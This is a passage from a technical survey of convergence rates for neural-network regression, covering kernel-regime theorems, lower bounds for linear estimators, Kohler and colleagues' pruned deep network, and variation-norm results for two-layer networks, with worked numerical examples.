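Zhou and colleagues transferred this rate to ReLU networks with L hidden layers of m neurons each. The inputs have length one and may follow any distribution on the sphere. The responses lie between −1 and 1, and 2b + g must exceed 1. For uniform inputs this last condition says only that a is greater than 1/2. Training changes all the hidden weights and leaves the output weights at their random values of ±1. With a constant step size of at most 1/5 and about n^(1/(2b+g)) steps, the risk is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of order

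n^(−2b/(2b+g)) · log⁴(n/δ),

provided that the network is wide enough.

The width conditions for zero training error depended heavily on a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix. The theorem needs no such bound, because gradient descent stops before it fits the directions with small eigenvalues.

The proof goes from the trained network to the target in four steps.

1. Replace the network by its linear approximation around the starting weights, evaluated at the final weights. The approximation fails where neurons switch between active and inactive. If a layer's weights have moved a distance r, at most about (L·m·r)^(2/3) of its m neurons have switched, which is a vanishing share as m grows. Because the risk concerns fresh inputs, this must hold at every point of the sphere and not only at the training inputs.
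2. Replace the linear approximation by gradient descent with the tangent kernel of the finite network at its random start.
3. Replace the finite network's kernel by its infinite-width limit. If the two kernels differ by at most e everywhere, the resulting predictions differ by at most a constant times t²·e.
4. Compare gradient descent with the limiting kernel to the target, as in the calculation above.

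Earlier proofs for two-layer networks omitted the third step and worked directly with the capacity of the finite network's random kernel. This works because the kernel of a two-layer network is a sum of independent contributions, one per neuron. In a deep network, each neuron's gradient also depends on the weights of the other layers, so the contributions are not independent.

Depth matters less in this theorem than the paper's title suggests. Zhou and colleagues initialize the last hidden layer with pairs of identical neurons whose output weights have opposite signs, so the network starts as the zero function. At this initialization, the gradient with respect to every earlier layer is zero, so only the last hidden layer enters the kernel, and the layers below it act as a fixed random transformation of the input.

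### The width in a worked example

If b = 1/2 and g = 1, the rate is n^(−1/2). With 1,000 examples, the rate is about 0.03 and training takes 32 steps. The network must be wide enough that the error from each of the first three steps of the proof falls below the rate.

| Step of the proof | Bound on the squared error | Width required | For n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network to linear approximation | L^(14/3)·t^(4/3)/m^(1/3) | L^14·n^3.5 | L^14 · 3 × 10^10 |
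| Linear approximation to finite-width kernel | L^(14/3)·t^(7/3)/m^(1/3) | L^14·n^5 | L^14 · 10^15 |
| Finite-width to infinite-width kernel | L·t⁴/m^(1/3) | L³·n^7.5 | L³ · 3 × 10^22 |

The third row has the largest power of n. With t = √n, the predictions of the two kernels stay within n^(−1/4) of each other only if the kernels agree to within n^(−5/4), or about 0.0002. Zhou and colleagues show that the kernel of a finite ReLU network is within about √L·m^(−1/6) of its limit. Halving this error takes 64 times as many neurons, which is why the exponent is as large as 7.5. (A looser bound in the paper's introduction would replace L³ by (dL)³.)

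The final condition on the width combines the rows and adds a further requirement. For three hidden layers and ten inputs, the width must be at least about 1.5 × 10^29 neurons per layer, with the unstated constant set to one. The logarithms also weaken the bound on the risk. Predicting zero everywhere has a risk of at most one, but with δ = 0.1 and other constants set to one, the bound falls below one only at about 5 × 10^11 examples.

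The algorithm still counts as efficient, because the width and the number of steps are polynomial in n, d and L. So does the stochastic gradient descent version, which needs n^((2b+1)/(2b+g)) steps on single examples. In the worked example, that is 1,000 single-example gradients, compared with 32,000 for full gradient descent.

The theorem shows that the network matches the kernel method's rate, but running the kernel method itself takes far less computation. For 1,000 examples, the kernel matrix has a million entries, and 32 steps take about 32 million multiplications. A network layer that connects 3 × 10^22 neurons to as many others has about 10^45 weights.

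### Other networks at the kernel rate

In 2021, Atsushi Nitanda and Taiji Suzuki proved the kernel rate for stochastic gradient descent on two-layer networks with smooth activation functions, but their proof needed a width exponential in n. In 2024, Mike Nguyen and Nicole Mücke proved the same rate for gradient descent with a width of order d⁵·√n in the worked example, which is about three million neurons for ten inputs and 1,000 examples.

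Smooth activation functions also reduce the width that deep networks need. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks*, study activation functions such as the logistic function and tanh, for which the finite-width kernel error falls like m^(−1/2) instead of m^(−1/6). An accuracy of n^(−5/4) therefore requires a width of n^2.5 instead of n^7.5. However, the width also contains a factor C^L that grows exponentially with depth L, whereas the ReLU result is polynomial in L.

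For two-layer ReLU networks, Yang and Li (2024), in *Gradient Descent Finds Over-Parameterized Neural Networks with Sharp Generalization for Nonparametric Regression*, allow any input distribution with a density on a bounded set and do not assume a particular decay of the eigenvalues. They compute the rate ε² from the eigenvalues themselves. With noise of variance one, it solves

(1/n) · Σ min(λᵢ, ε²) = ε⁴.

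This is the earlier balance in another form, since the number of eigenvalues above ε², divided by n, is then roughly ε². Training stops at a time of order 1/ε². The theorem covers targets in the kernel's function space, so b = 1/2.

Yang and Li recount that Namjoon Suh and colleagues proved the optimal kernel rate for deep ReLU networks in 2022, although Zhou and colleagues describe their own 2026 ReLU result as the first of its kind for deep networks. The 2022 theorem requires uniform inputs on the sphere, a penalty on the weights and a width of order L^20·n^24. The 2026 theorem allows arbitrary inputs on the sphere and targets of any relative smoothness b with 2b + g > 1, and it uses ordinary gradient descent without a penalty.

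| Theorem | Network | Width for b = 1/2 and g close to 1, leading power of n | For n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitanda and Suzuki | Two-layer, smooth | Exponential in n | – |
| Nguyen and Mücke | Two-layer, smooth | n^0.5 | 32 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Deep, smooth | n^2.5 | 3 × 10^7 |
| Yang and Li | Two-layer, ReLU | n^6.25 | 6 × 10^18 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Deep, ReLU | n^7.5 | 3 × 10^22 |
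| Suh and colleagues | Deep, ReLU | n^24 | 10^72 |

The last column omits the factors that depend on d and L.

Two variants change the training method. Yang and Li (2024), in *Sharp Generalization for Nonparametric Regression in Interpolation Space by Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, multiply each gradient by a fixed matrix, called a preconditioner. This replaces the tangent kernel with one that has the same eigenfunctions but faster-decaying eigenvalues. For uniform inputs on the sphere and targets with b of at least 3/2, the method reaches n^(−2b/(2b+g)) without logarithms. The theorem of Zhou and colleagues gives plain gradient descent the same exponent for targets this smooth, so the preconditioner improves only the logarithmic factors. The slower rate that Yang and Li contrast with their own is the rate of plain gradient descent at b = 1/2.

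*Gradient Descent with Projection Finds Over-Parameterized Neural Networks for Learning Low-Degree Polynomials* (Yang and Li, 2026) studies targets that are polynomials of degree k in d variables on the sphere. The tangent kernel of a plain two-layer ReLU network has eigenvalue zero at every odd degree from three upwards, so Yang and Li add a second group of trainable weights that makes these eigenvalues nonzero. They then project the training onto the kernel's leading eigenfunctions. With n examples, the risk is of order d^k/n once n is at least of order d^(2k). For a quadratic in ten variables and 10,000 examples, that is about 0.01. If the degree is unknown, a further procedure finds it from the data.

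The features in what they call feature learning are still the eigenfunctions of a kernel fixed before training. The responses influence at most how many of these eigenfunctions the method keeps.

### What the kernel rate means for a composition

In the kernel theorems, the same kernel defines both the estimator and the class of functions on which the estimator is optimal. To see what they give for a composition, return to the target

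f₀(x) = h(f₁(x₁) + … + f₁₀(x₁₀)),

whose pieces have smoothness 2. As an ordinary function of ten variables it also has smoothness 2. For uniform inputs on the sphere this means b = 2/10 and g = 9/10, so the kernel rate is n^(−4/13). This is Stone's rate for the sphere, which is nine-dimensional. At a million examples it equals 0.014, some 900 times the compositional rate n^(−4/5). The required width rises to about n^10.2, which is 10^61 neurons.

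The comparison so far is between two upper bounds, so the kernel method might do better on compositions than its general guarantee. In the formula for its risk, the noise term t^g/n does not depend on the target, and the other term depends on it only through the size of the coefficients cᵢ. Compositional structure therefore helps only if it makes the coefficients decay faster than those of other functions with the same smoothness.

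### The wavelet lower bound

For some simple compositions the coefficients decay no faster. The cleanest proof is for a different classical method, the wavelet series estimator. Wavelets are localised waves, and products of one-variable wavelets form a basis for functions on the cube [0,1]^d. The estimator estimates each wavelet's coefficient by averaging Yᵢ times the wavelet's value at Xᵢ over the data. It keeps a chosen set of coefficients and sets the rest to zero.

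Let f₀(x) = h(x₁ + … + x_d), where h has smoothness a ≤ 1, and let the inputs be uniform on the cube. Keeping a coefficient costs at least 1/n in noise, and omitting it costs its square. Even someone who knew f₀ and picked the best set would have a risk of at least

Σ min(1/n, coefficient²).

Now choose h to oscillate at scale 2^(−j). The function f₀ then consists of parallel ridges that cross the cube diagonally. The wavelets have sides parallel to the axes, so no small number of them can reproduce the ridges. About 2^(jd) coefficients are nonzero, each with a square of order 2^(−j(2a+d)). If j is such that this square equals 1/n, there are n^(d/(2a+d)) coefficients that each cost 1/n. The risk is then at least of order

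n^(−2a/(2a+d)),

whereas the minimax rate for this kind of composition is n^(−2a/(2a+1)). For ten inputs, a = 1 and a million examples, the first is 0.1 and the second 0.0001. The wavelet estimator has to determine about 100,000 coefficients to describe a function of one variable.

A similar counting argument applies to kernels. Suppose a method multiplies each Fourier coefficient by a fixed factor, chosen without looking at the responses, and the target may be a single wave of frequency k and height k^(−a) in an unknown direction. There are about k^d such waves. If the method keeps them all, noise contributes k^d/n to the squared error. If it suppresses them, the missed wave contributes k^(−2a). At k = n^(1/(2a+d)) both contributions equal n^(−2a/(2a+d)), and no choice of fixed factors gives an error of smaller order. Gradient descent with the tangent kernel does essentially the same with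 spherical harmonics, because the kernel treats all directions alike.

### The convex-hull argument

A more general argument covers every linear estimator, meaning any method whose prediction has the form

f̂(x) = Σ Yᵢ · wᵢ(x),

where the functions wᵢ may depend on the inputs X₁, …, Xₙ but not on the responses. Kernel ridge regression is linear in this sense, and so is gradient descent with a fixed kernel from a zero start, if the stopping time is fixed in advance. Hayakawa and Suzuki, in *On the minimax optimality and superiority of deep neural network learning*, proved that a linear estimator cannot distinguish a class of functions from its convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of functions in the class.

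The risk of a linear estimator is a noise term that is the same for every target, plus the squared distance between f₀ and what the estimator would return without noise. The difference between these two functions is linear in f₀, so the squared distance is convex in f₀. If the target is an average of several functions, the risk is therefore at most the average of their risks. This means the worst-case risk over the convex hull is no larger than over the original class, so a linear estimator can learn the original class no faster than it could learn the whole hull.

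For step functions, the hull is much richer than the class, because an average of many single steps with jumps at different places can be any increasing function from 0 to 1. Hayakawa and Suzuki showed that linear estimators of piecewise constant functions cannot converge faster than n^(−1/2), while deep networks reach 1/n up to logarithms. For example, a local average over a window of width w blurs each jump, which adds about w to the error, and noise adds about 1/(nw). The total is smallest when w is about n^(−1/2), which gives an error of the same order. With a million examples, the two rates are 0.001 and 0.000001, ignoring logarithms. The upper bound for deep networks is again proved for the exact minimiser, since Hayakawa and Suzuki assume ideal optimisation.

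Ridge functions h(w·x) with an unknown direction w behave the same way. Their averages include mixtures of waves in all directions, which need not have a preferred direction. Hayakawa and Suzuki list this class among several known cases where networks outperform linear methods because the class is not convex.

However, some compositional classes are convex. The average of two additive functions is additive, so the argument does not show that linear methods are at a disadvantage for additive models. A linear method whose kernel is a sum of one-variable kernels reaches the rate n^(−2a/(2a+1)). The tangent kernel of a fully connected network does not have this form, and its noise term grows with all d variables even when the target is additive.

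These lower bounds also apply to trained networks in the kernel regime. Once the first three errors in the table of widths are smaller than the kernel method's risk, the network's risk is close to the kernel method's on both good and bad targets, and increasing the width only brings it closer. Any network that reaches the compositional rate on ridge functions must therefore leave the kernel regime.

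### Deep compositions of one variable

The arguments above compare kernels with compositions in many variables. In *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning*, Ganguli and Constantinescu (July 2026) looked for a kernel disadvantage that grows with the depth of the composition for inputs on a circle. Their example is the sawtooth, which is built from the tent function. The tent function rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of [0,1] and falls back to 0 on the second half. Composing L copies of it gives a triangle wave with 2^(L−1) peaks, which a network with L layers of two neurons each can represent exactly.

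A wave of frequency 2^(L−1) accounts for 98.6% of the sawtooth's variance. On the circle, the tangent kernel of a network with D layers has eigenvalues of order D²/k² at frequency k. Depth changes only the factor D², so the eigenvalues decay equally fast for shallow and deep networks. The eigenvalue at the sawtooth's main frequency is therefore of order D²/4^L.

Ganguli and Constantinescu conclude from this that kernel regression needs at least on the order of 4^L examples for a fixed error, whereas the exact minimiser over small deep networks needs about L⁴, up to logarithmic factors. For L = 12, 4^L is about 17 million and L⁴ is about 21,000.

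The proof of the first figure has a gap. It applies a lower bound for the hardest function in a ball of the kernel's function space to the sawtooth, which lies in that ball but need not be its hardest member. A direct count gives a smaller number. There are only about 2^L waves with frequencies up to 2^(L−1), and fitting them all adds about 2^L/n to the risk, so on the order of 2^L examples are enough to learn the main wave, up to a logarithmic factor. The figure 4^L describes the training time, since a direction with eigenvalue D²/4^L takes time of order 4^L/D² to fit.

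The disadvantage still grows exponentially in L, but it appears only at larger L. With constants set to one, 2^L overtakes L⁴ after L = 16, and at L = 12 the kernel would need only 4,096 examples. For any fixed L, 2^L is a constant, so it does not affect the exponent of n.

We also know how to run only one of the two methods being compared. Ganguli and Constantinescu tried to fit the sawtooth with many architectures and training methods, including one that started from the exact solution's weights. For L ≥ 5, every run ended at an error of about 1/12, the same as a constant prediction.

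They prove that the kernel has no exponential disadvantage when the target has only low frequencies. In their experiments with low-frequency cosine waves and 5,000 examples, the kernel's error was about 10^(−11), compared with 10^(−7) for a wide two-layer network.

In their last experiment, ordinary training outperformed the kernel on a composition. The target is the product of four of thirty inputs, each equal to +1 or −1. With 10,000 examples, kernel regression had an error of 1.01, no better than predicting zero. A two-layer network of 512 neurons, trained with the gradient method Adam, had an error of 3 × 10^(−7). There are 27,405 ways to choose four of the thirty inputs, and a kernel that treats all inputs alike has to learn a coefficient for each of these products to find the one in the target.

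## A pruned deep network trained at the optimal rate for smooth functions

The kernel theorems measure smoothness relative to a kernel, which matches ordinary smoothness only for convenient input distributions, such as the uniform distribution on a sphere. In August 2026, Kohler and colleagues proved that a deep network trained by gradient descent reaches Stone's rate n^(−2b/(2b+d)), up to logarithmic factors, for functions of ordinary smoothness b and any bounded inputs.

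### The procedure

The network has L hidden layers of m logistic neurons each. The estimate takes five steps.

1. Draw the weights between the input and the first hidden layer uniformly from a wide interval [−A, A], and the weights between hidden layers uniformly from [−B, B], where B is a constant. Set the output weights to zero.
2. For every neuron above the first hidden layer, pick r neurons of the layer below at random. Keep the connections from these r neurons and delete the others for good.
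3. Run gradient descent on all remaining weights. At each step, try the step size 1/n and keep halving it until the training error falls by at least half the step size times the squared length of the gradient.
4. Stop as soon as the step sizes add up to 1.
5. Cut off the output of the network at plus and minus a multiple of log n.

The network is pruned before training and without using the data, whereas pruning usually deletes small weights after training. The method therefore avoids searching for the best placement of the active weights, a search that least squares over sparse networks requires. The pruned network still has far more weights than there are examples.

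The third step is a version of a line search that Larry Armijo proposed in 1966. The step size is never halved below 1/((log n)^(2L+3) · m^(3/2)), because a step that small almost certainly lowers the training error by enough. Training therefore takes at least n steps and at most about 2 · (log n)^(2L+3) · m^(3/2), which is polynomial in n if the width m is.

### The theorem

Suppose that the inputs are bounded, that the responses have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, and that the regression function has smoothness b. Choose r ≥ 4(b + d)², L ≥ log₂(b + d), and A of order n^(1/(2b+d)) · log n. If m is large enough but grows no faster than some power of n, then

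R(f̂) ≤ C · (log n)^(4dL+3) · n^(−2b/(2b+d)).

The right value of A depends on the unknown smoothness b, and the theorem does not say how to choose it from the data.

The theorem settles the exponent, but its logarithmic factor makes the bound too large to guarantee anything at any feasible sample size. For b = d = 1, one hidden layer is enough, and the factor is (log n)^7. With C = 1, the bound then falls below one only at about 4 × 10^16 examples. For b = 2 and d = 10, the factor is (log n)^163, and the bound falls below one at about 10^2100 examples.

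### Hidden weights that fit by chance

The proof starts from an approximation theorem in Kohler's *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network regression* (2025). According to the theorem, K^d groups of r small networks can together approximate any function of smoothness b to within a constant times K^(−b). The small networks have fixed depth and width, their input weights are at most of order K · log K, and their other hidden weights stay below a constant. With K = n^(1/(2b+d)), the squared error equals Stone's rate, and the input weights fit inside the interval [−A, A].

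Each neuron in the last hidden layer of the pruned network, together with everything that feeds into it, is a small random network. If m is large enough, then for every small network in Kohler's construction, one of these random networks has all its weights within n^(−3) of the required values. The pruned network then approximates f₀ with suitable output weights, without any change to its hidden weights.

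Training still has to find output weights that do the job. Let w* be the weight vector that has these good output weights and leaves every hidden weight at its starting value, and let D be the distance from the starting weights to w*. The proof compares each gradient step with a step on the network's linear approximation around the current weights. For this approximation the training error is convex, so standard arguments apply. Up to constants and logarithms, they give

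final training error ≤ training error at w* + √m · D² + (average of Yᵢ²)/n.

The factor √m bounds how quickly the network's gradient changes as the weights move. The middle term is small because w* spreads its output weights over many copies of the same small networks. If one set of small networks approximates f₀ with output weights aⱼ, then using I near-identical sets, each with output weights aⱼ/I, gives the same function and makes the sum of squared output weights I times smaller. A very wide network contains enough copies to make D tiny.

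Kohler remarked that the 2025 rate also holds if gradient descent changes only the output weights and leaves the hidden weights fixed. For shallow networks, Braun and colleagues had already replaced gradient descent with linear least squares on the output weights, which only requires solving a system of linear equations. They proved the same 1/√n rate for this method, and in many of their simulations it predicted better than standard shallow networks. They called the mechanism "representation guessing", as opposed to representation learning.

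### Earlier rates

Braun and colleagues proved the 1/√n rate, the first result in the series of papers that led to the August theorem. They also proved a lower bound showing that, for large d, the exponent 1/2 is close to the best possible on their Fourier class.

The next papers studied overparameterised deep networks, where Kohler and Krzyżak's worst case had cast doubt even on convergence. Drews and Kohler (2022), in *On the universal consistency of an over-parametrized deep neural network estimate*, proved that such a network, trained differently, is universally consistent, meaning that its risk tends to zero for every distribution of the data with finite E[Y²], but the theorem does not show how fast. They limited the range of the starting weights and stopped training after a number of steps only slightly larger than the reciprocal of the step size.

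Within months, Kohler and Krzyżak (2022) showed in *Analysis of the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network* that the risk of the network they studied converges at a rate close to n^(−1/(1+d)). This is Stone's rate for smoothness 1/2, so the result was nearly optimal only for very rough functions. With ten inputs, halving the risk at this rate takes about 2,000 times as much data. The training error included a penalty on the weights. Drews and Kohler (2023) removed this penalty in *Analysis of the expected L₂ error of an over-parametrized deep neural network*.

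Kohler's approximation theorem then extended the rate to every smoothness b ≥ 1/2, in the form n^(−2b/(2b+d)+ε), where ε can be any positive number and the constant factor depends on ε. Kohler and Krzyżak (2025), in *Statistically guided deep learning*, kept this rate while choosing the step size and the number of steps from the data. In April 2025 they listed as an open problem whether the result also holds with ε = 0. The August theorem shows that it does, up to logarithmic factors.

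### Removing the loss in the exponent

The loss came from the bound on the estimation error. Counting weights is useless for so large a network, so the proofs use the fact that no weight moves far. Under the line search, the distance between the current and the starting weights is at most

√(2 · S · average of Yᵢ²),

where S is the sum of the step sizes so far. Since training stops when S reaches 1, every weight stays within a multiple of log n of its starting value.

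A logistic network with bounded weights has k-th derivatives of order at most A^k, for every k. A polynomial of degree k − 1 therefore closely approximates the network on a cube with sides of about 1/A, and about A^d such cubes cover the inputs. Up to logarithmic factors, the trained network behaves as if it had A^d = n^(d/(2b+d)) free coefficients, however many neurons it has. Dividing this number by n gives an estimation error of n^(−2b/(2b+d)).

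However, the output weights also affect the size of the derivatives. Their sum can be as large as m · log n, which is a power of n, and the number of coefficients contains this sum raised to the power d/k as a factor. For fixed k, this factor is a small power of n, which is where the ε came from. Kohler and colleagues worked out how the other constants depend on k, so they could let k grow like log n. Because n^(1/log n) equals e for every n, the factor is then bounded by a constant. The high polynomial degree adds a factor of about (log n)^(3dL), the largest part of the (log n)^(4dL+3) in the theorem.

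This argument needs a smooth activation function. For deep ReLU networks, Kohler and Krzyżak had used a different measure of capacity in 2023 to prove a rate of n^(−b/(2b+d)+ε), which has only half the optimal exponent.

### Inputs near a manifold

The readings of ten engine sensors may depend almost entirely on the engine's speed and load. The inputs then lie near a two-dimensional surface in ten-dimensional space. The second theorem of Kohler and colleagues covers inputs near a d*-dimensional manifold. They define this as a set covered by finitely many patches, each the image of a d*-dimensional cube under a map that changes distances by at most a constant factor. If A is of order n^(1/(2b+d*)) · log n, the risk is at most of order

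(log n)^(4d*L+d+3) · n^(−2b/(2b+d*)).

For b = 2, d = 10 and d* = 2, the exponent improves from 2/7 to 2/3. With a million examples, this lowers the rate from 0.019 to 0.0001, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The proof is almost the same as before. A d*-dimensional manifold meets only about A^(d*) of the cubes with side 1/A, so the network has fewer free coefficients where the inputs lie. The approximating network still covers all d dimensions, which requires more neurons, but the extra neurons do not increase the estimation error.

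In their paper on dependent data, Kohler and colleagues had already proved this rate with a loss of ε for inputs exactly on a manifold. There the examples may depend on one another, provided that the dependence fades exponentially fast over time. The August theorem requires independent examples but allows the inputs to lie at a distance of up to

n^(−1/(2b+d*)) · (log n)^(−4L−1)

from the manifold. In the example with ten sensors, L is at least 4. At a million examples the first factor is 0.1 and the second about 4 × 10^(−20), so the permitted distance is about 4 × 10^(−21). This is far below the rounding error of ordinary double-precision numbers, about 10^(−16). At realistic sample sizes, the inputs must in effect lie on the manifold. Yuling Jiao and colleagues had shown in 2023 that exact least squares can also exploit inputs near a manifold.

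### The width condition

The theorem requires the width m to grow faster than

n^(8·L·r^(L−1)·(d+1) + 10).

Most of the exponent comes from the number of random draws needed to get the right weights. The proof allows for L·r^(L−1)·(d+1) weights in each small network. A weight drawn from [−A, A] lands within n^(−3) of its required value with a probability of roughly n^(−4) or more. All the weights of one small network therefore match with a probability of about n^(−E), where E = 4·L·r^(L−1)·(d+1), so a match takes about n^E attempts. With m neurons available for copies, D² is of order n^(E+4)/m. The term √m · D² in the bound on the training error must stay below 1/n, so m must be at least n^(2E+10).

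For b = d = 1, with L = 1 and r = 16, the exponent is 26. With the constant set to one, a sample of 100 then requires more than 10^52 neurons, although Kohler's approximating network uses only about 80. The upper limit on the number of gradient steps is about 4 × 10^81. For b = 2 and d = 10, with L = 4 and r = 576, the exponent is about 6.7 × 10^10. At n = 100, the required width has about 135 billion digits.

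In ten dimensions, this condition is much worse than those in the two earlier papers, whose networks consist of many small, fully connected networks side by side:

| Theorem | What the condition counts | Exponent of n for b = d = 1 | Exponent of n for b = 2, d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohler | Small networks | 186 | 2.5 million |
| Kohler and Krzyżak (2025) | Small networks | 14,175 | 27 million |
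| Kohler and colleagues (August 2026) | Neurons per layer | 26 | 67 billion |

In the earlier papers, the small networks are built into the design and only their weights have to match by chance, whereas in the pruned network the connections are random too. The proof relies on finding small networks shaped like trees, in which no two neurons share an input neuron from a hidden layer. Such a tree grows by a factor of r with each layer, which explains the term r^(L−1).

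The width is polynomial in n for any fixed d but not polynomial in d, so the method is efficient only if we treat d as a constant.

### Simulations

Kohler and colleagues also tested their method on simulated data with one input variable, but in a setting the theorem doesn't cover. They used a network with 2,000 neurons per layer, four hidden layers, r = 8 and about 60,000 weights, and trained it on at most 400 examples. The theorem requires r ≥ 16 when b = d = 1, and with four hidden layers its width condition would be n^262,154. The regression function also jumps by 0.5 at x = −0.5, so it belongs to none of the theorem's smoothness classes.

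They held out a fifth of each sample to choose A and the stopping time. The competitors were smoothing splines and fully connected networks with one, three or five hidden layers. These networks had at most 200 neurons per layer, and Kohler and colleagues trained them with Adam from a standard initialisation. The table gives the median risk over 50 samples:

| Method | Low noise, n = 100 | n = 200 | n = 400 | High noise, n = 100 | n = 200 | n = 400 |
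|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruned network | 0.0040 | 0.0025 | 0.0018 | 0.0086 | 0.0056 | 0.0035 |
| One hidden layer | 0.0194 | 0.0181 | 0.0179 | 0.0199 | 0.0193 | 0.0178 |
| Three hidden layers | 0.0045 | 0.0024 | 0.0019 | 0.0136 | 0.0067 | 0.0037 |
| Five hidden layers | 0.0044 | 0.0025 | 0.0014 | 0.0146 | 0.0075 | 0.0039 |
| Smoothing spline | 0.0035 | 0.0023 | 0.0016 | 0.0076 | 0.0053 | 0.0033 |

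The pruned network clearly beats the standard networks when the data are few and noisy. With low noise the deeper networks do about as well, and at 400 examples the one with five hidden layers has the smallest error of all. The spline has a slightly smaller median error than the pruned network in all six settings and takes far less computation.

The advantage over standard networks may come from the wide range of starting weights rather than from pruning. On a similar problem, Kohler and Krzyżak found in 2025 that a four-layer network with a standard initialisation fitted only a constant. The fit improved greatly when they drew the input weights from [−1000, 1000] and the other hidden weights from [−20, 20]. The 2026 comparison does not include an unpruned network with the same wide range of starting weights, so it cannot separate the two effects.

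The 2025 simulations support one part of the theory. With 100 examples, the median error fell from 0.0065 to 0.0032 as the number of weights grew from 34,000 to 136,000, and there was no visible overfitting even at 272,000 weights. In the theory, the range A of the input weights is the main control on capacity, but changing A from 10 to 1,000 made no clear difference to the error. The stopping time mattered more in the 2026 experiment. With 100 noisy examples, the median error was 0.0095 when training stopped at a step-size sum of 0.1, 0.0065 at 0.5, and 0.0086 at 1, the value in the theorem.

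### A usable width and the compositional rate

A much smaller width may well be enough. The proof relies on near-exact copies of one particular approximating network appearing among the random neurons, whereas training can combine those neurons in any way that fits f₀. The shallow networks of Braun and colleagues also use random hidden weights and reach their rate with fewer weights than examples. For two-layer networks with smooth activation functions, Nguyen and Mücke's kernel theorem requires a width of only about √n, apart from factors that depend on d. No comparable argument is known for the pruned deep network at Stone's rate.

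The compositional rate is harder to reach. For the earlier ten-variable target h(f₁(x₁) + … + f₁₀(x₁₀)), with pieces of smoothness 2, the August theorem gives only n^(−2/7) up to logarithms, compared with n^(−4/5) for exact least squares over sparse networks. Kohler expected the 2025 theorem to extend easily to sums of smooth functions that each depend on at most d* of the inputs, with d* replacing d in the rate, but listed the extension to compositions as an open problem.

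Hayakawa and Suzuki's convex-hull argument helps explain the difference. The proof for the pruned network also works if the hidden weights stay fixed. With step sizes chosen in advance, that version of the method is a linear estimator, apart from the final cut-off. The argument rules out a linear method for ridge functions, which are among the simplest compositions, but not for sums of functions of d* variables, because these form a convex class, as additive models do. A proof for compositions would therefore have to show that gradient descent moves the hidden weights in a useful direction, whereas the present proof only has to show that they do not move too far.

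## Two-layer networks whose hidden weights move

To reach the fast rate for ridge functions, training has to turn the hidden weights towards useful directions. The simplest network where this is possible has one hidden layer. For these networks, theorists have found the optimal rate over a natural class of functions and an estimator that reaches it. But the general proofs that gradient descent finds this estimator assume infinitely many neurons and don't bound the training time.

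### A convex problem over neurons

Let the inputs lie in the unit ball, and write the network as

f(x) = Σ aⱼ · max(wⱼ·x − sⱼ, 0),

where each direction wⱼ has length one. The training error is convex in the output weights aⱼ but not in the directions wⱼ and the shifts sⱼ. Bach (2014), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks*, avoids the nonconvex part by including every possible neuron from the start, most of them with output weight zero. The unknown is then a measure, which assigns an amount of output weight to each set of neurons. The output of the network is linear in this measure, so the training error is convex in it.

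Since a network with every possible neuron can fit any data, Bach limits the total output weight, Σ |aⱼ|. The variation norm of a function is the smallest total output weight with which neurons can represent it. A single neuron has norm at most one, whatever the dimension. Minimising the training error over all functions with norm at most V is a convex problem with infinitely many unknowns. One of its solutions uses at most n neurons, but we do not know in advance which ones, whereas the solution in kernel regression combines n known functions, one for each training input.

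Penalising the squares of the output weights instead of their absolute values turns the same construction into a kernel method. Suppose a function spreads a total weight of one evenly over a fraction q of all neurons, giving a weight density of 1/q there. The average absolute density is one for every q, but the average squared density is 1/q, which grows without bound as the weight concentrates on a single neuron. Unlike the variation norm, the kernel norm therefore penalises a function for relying on a few directions.

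This difference lets the convex estimator adapt to hidden structure. For functions of smoothness 1 that depend on the input only through s unknown linear combinations of its coordinates, Bach's bound falls like n^(−1/(s+3)), up to a logarithm. For a sum of ridge functions the rate is n^(−1/4), and for a sum of a fixed number of neurons it is n^(−1/2). Only the choice of V differs between these cases. Bach states these bounds for losses with bounded slope, but balancing the errors for squared loss gives the same powers of n.

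The bounds are far from optimal. For s = 2, the minimax rate is n^(−1/2), while Bach's is n^(−1/5). At a million examples, the minimax rate is 0.001 and Bach's is 0.063.

### The optimal rate under weight decay

Weight decay is a common training option that adds a multiple of

½ Σ (aⱼ² + ‖wⱼ‖²)

to the training error, where the vectors wⱼ may now have any length. If we multiply wⱼ and sⱼ by a positive number and divide aⱼ by it, the function does not change. The penalty on a neuron is smallest when |aⱼ| = ‖wⱼ‖, and it then equals |aⱼ|·‖wⱼ‖, which is the neuron's contribution to the variation norm. With at least n neurons, weight decay therefore leads to the same solutions as a penalty on the variation norm.

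Parhi and Nowak (2021), in *Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks*, used this equivalence to determine the rate. They allow the network to add a linear function without penalty. If the target has bounded norm, the global minimiser has risk of order

n^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)),

up to logarithmic factors, and no method has a better exponent. As d grows, the exponent falls only to 1/2. For linear estimators, they proved that the worst-case risk is at least of order n^(−3/(d+3)). At a million examples, without constants and logarithms, the two rates are:

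| Inputs | Weight decay, global minimiser | Lower bound for linear estimators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000016 | 0.000032 |
| 10 | 0.00041 | 0.041 |
| 100 | 0.00090 | 0.67 |

Apart from linear functions, the functions with norm at most one are the convex hull of single neurons and their negatives. By Hayakawa and Suzuki's argument, the lower bound for linear estimators therefore holds even when the target is a single neuron with unknown direction and shift. With ten inputs, such a target has only about a dozen unknown parameters.

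A function has a finite norm, and so belongs to this class, if its derivatives up to order (d+3)/2, rounded up, are bounded. For ten inputs, that means seven derivatives. The class also contains functions with kinks, such as individual neurons, but Parhi and Nowak's exponent for it is exactly the one Stone's formula gives for smoothness (d+3)/2. *Optimal rates of approximation by shallow ReLUᵏ neural networks* (2023) confirms that this exponent is optimal and shows that least squares over shallow ReLU networks reaches Stone's rate for every smoothness below (d+3)/2.

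Ridge functions of smoothness 2 have finite variation norm in any dimension. For ten inputs, however, the general bound of n^(−13/23) is slower than the ridge functions' compositional rate of n^(−4/5). The earlier target h(f₁(x₁) + … + f₁₀(x₁₀)), with pieces of smoothness 2, need not have finite variation norm, because its outer function acts on a nonlinear combination of the inputs. *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* (Huang, Rosasco and colleagues, 2026) extended norm-based risk bounds to deep networks and compositional targets, but did not analyse a training algorithm.

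### The search for the next neuron

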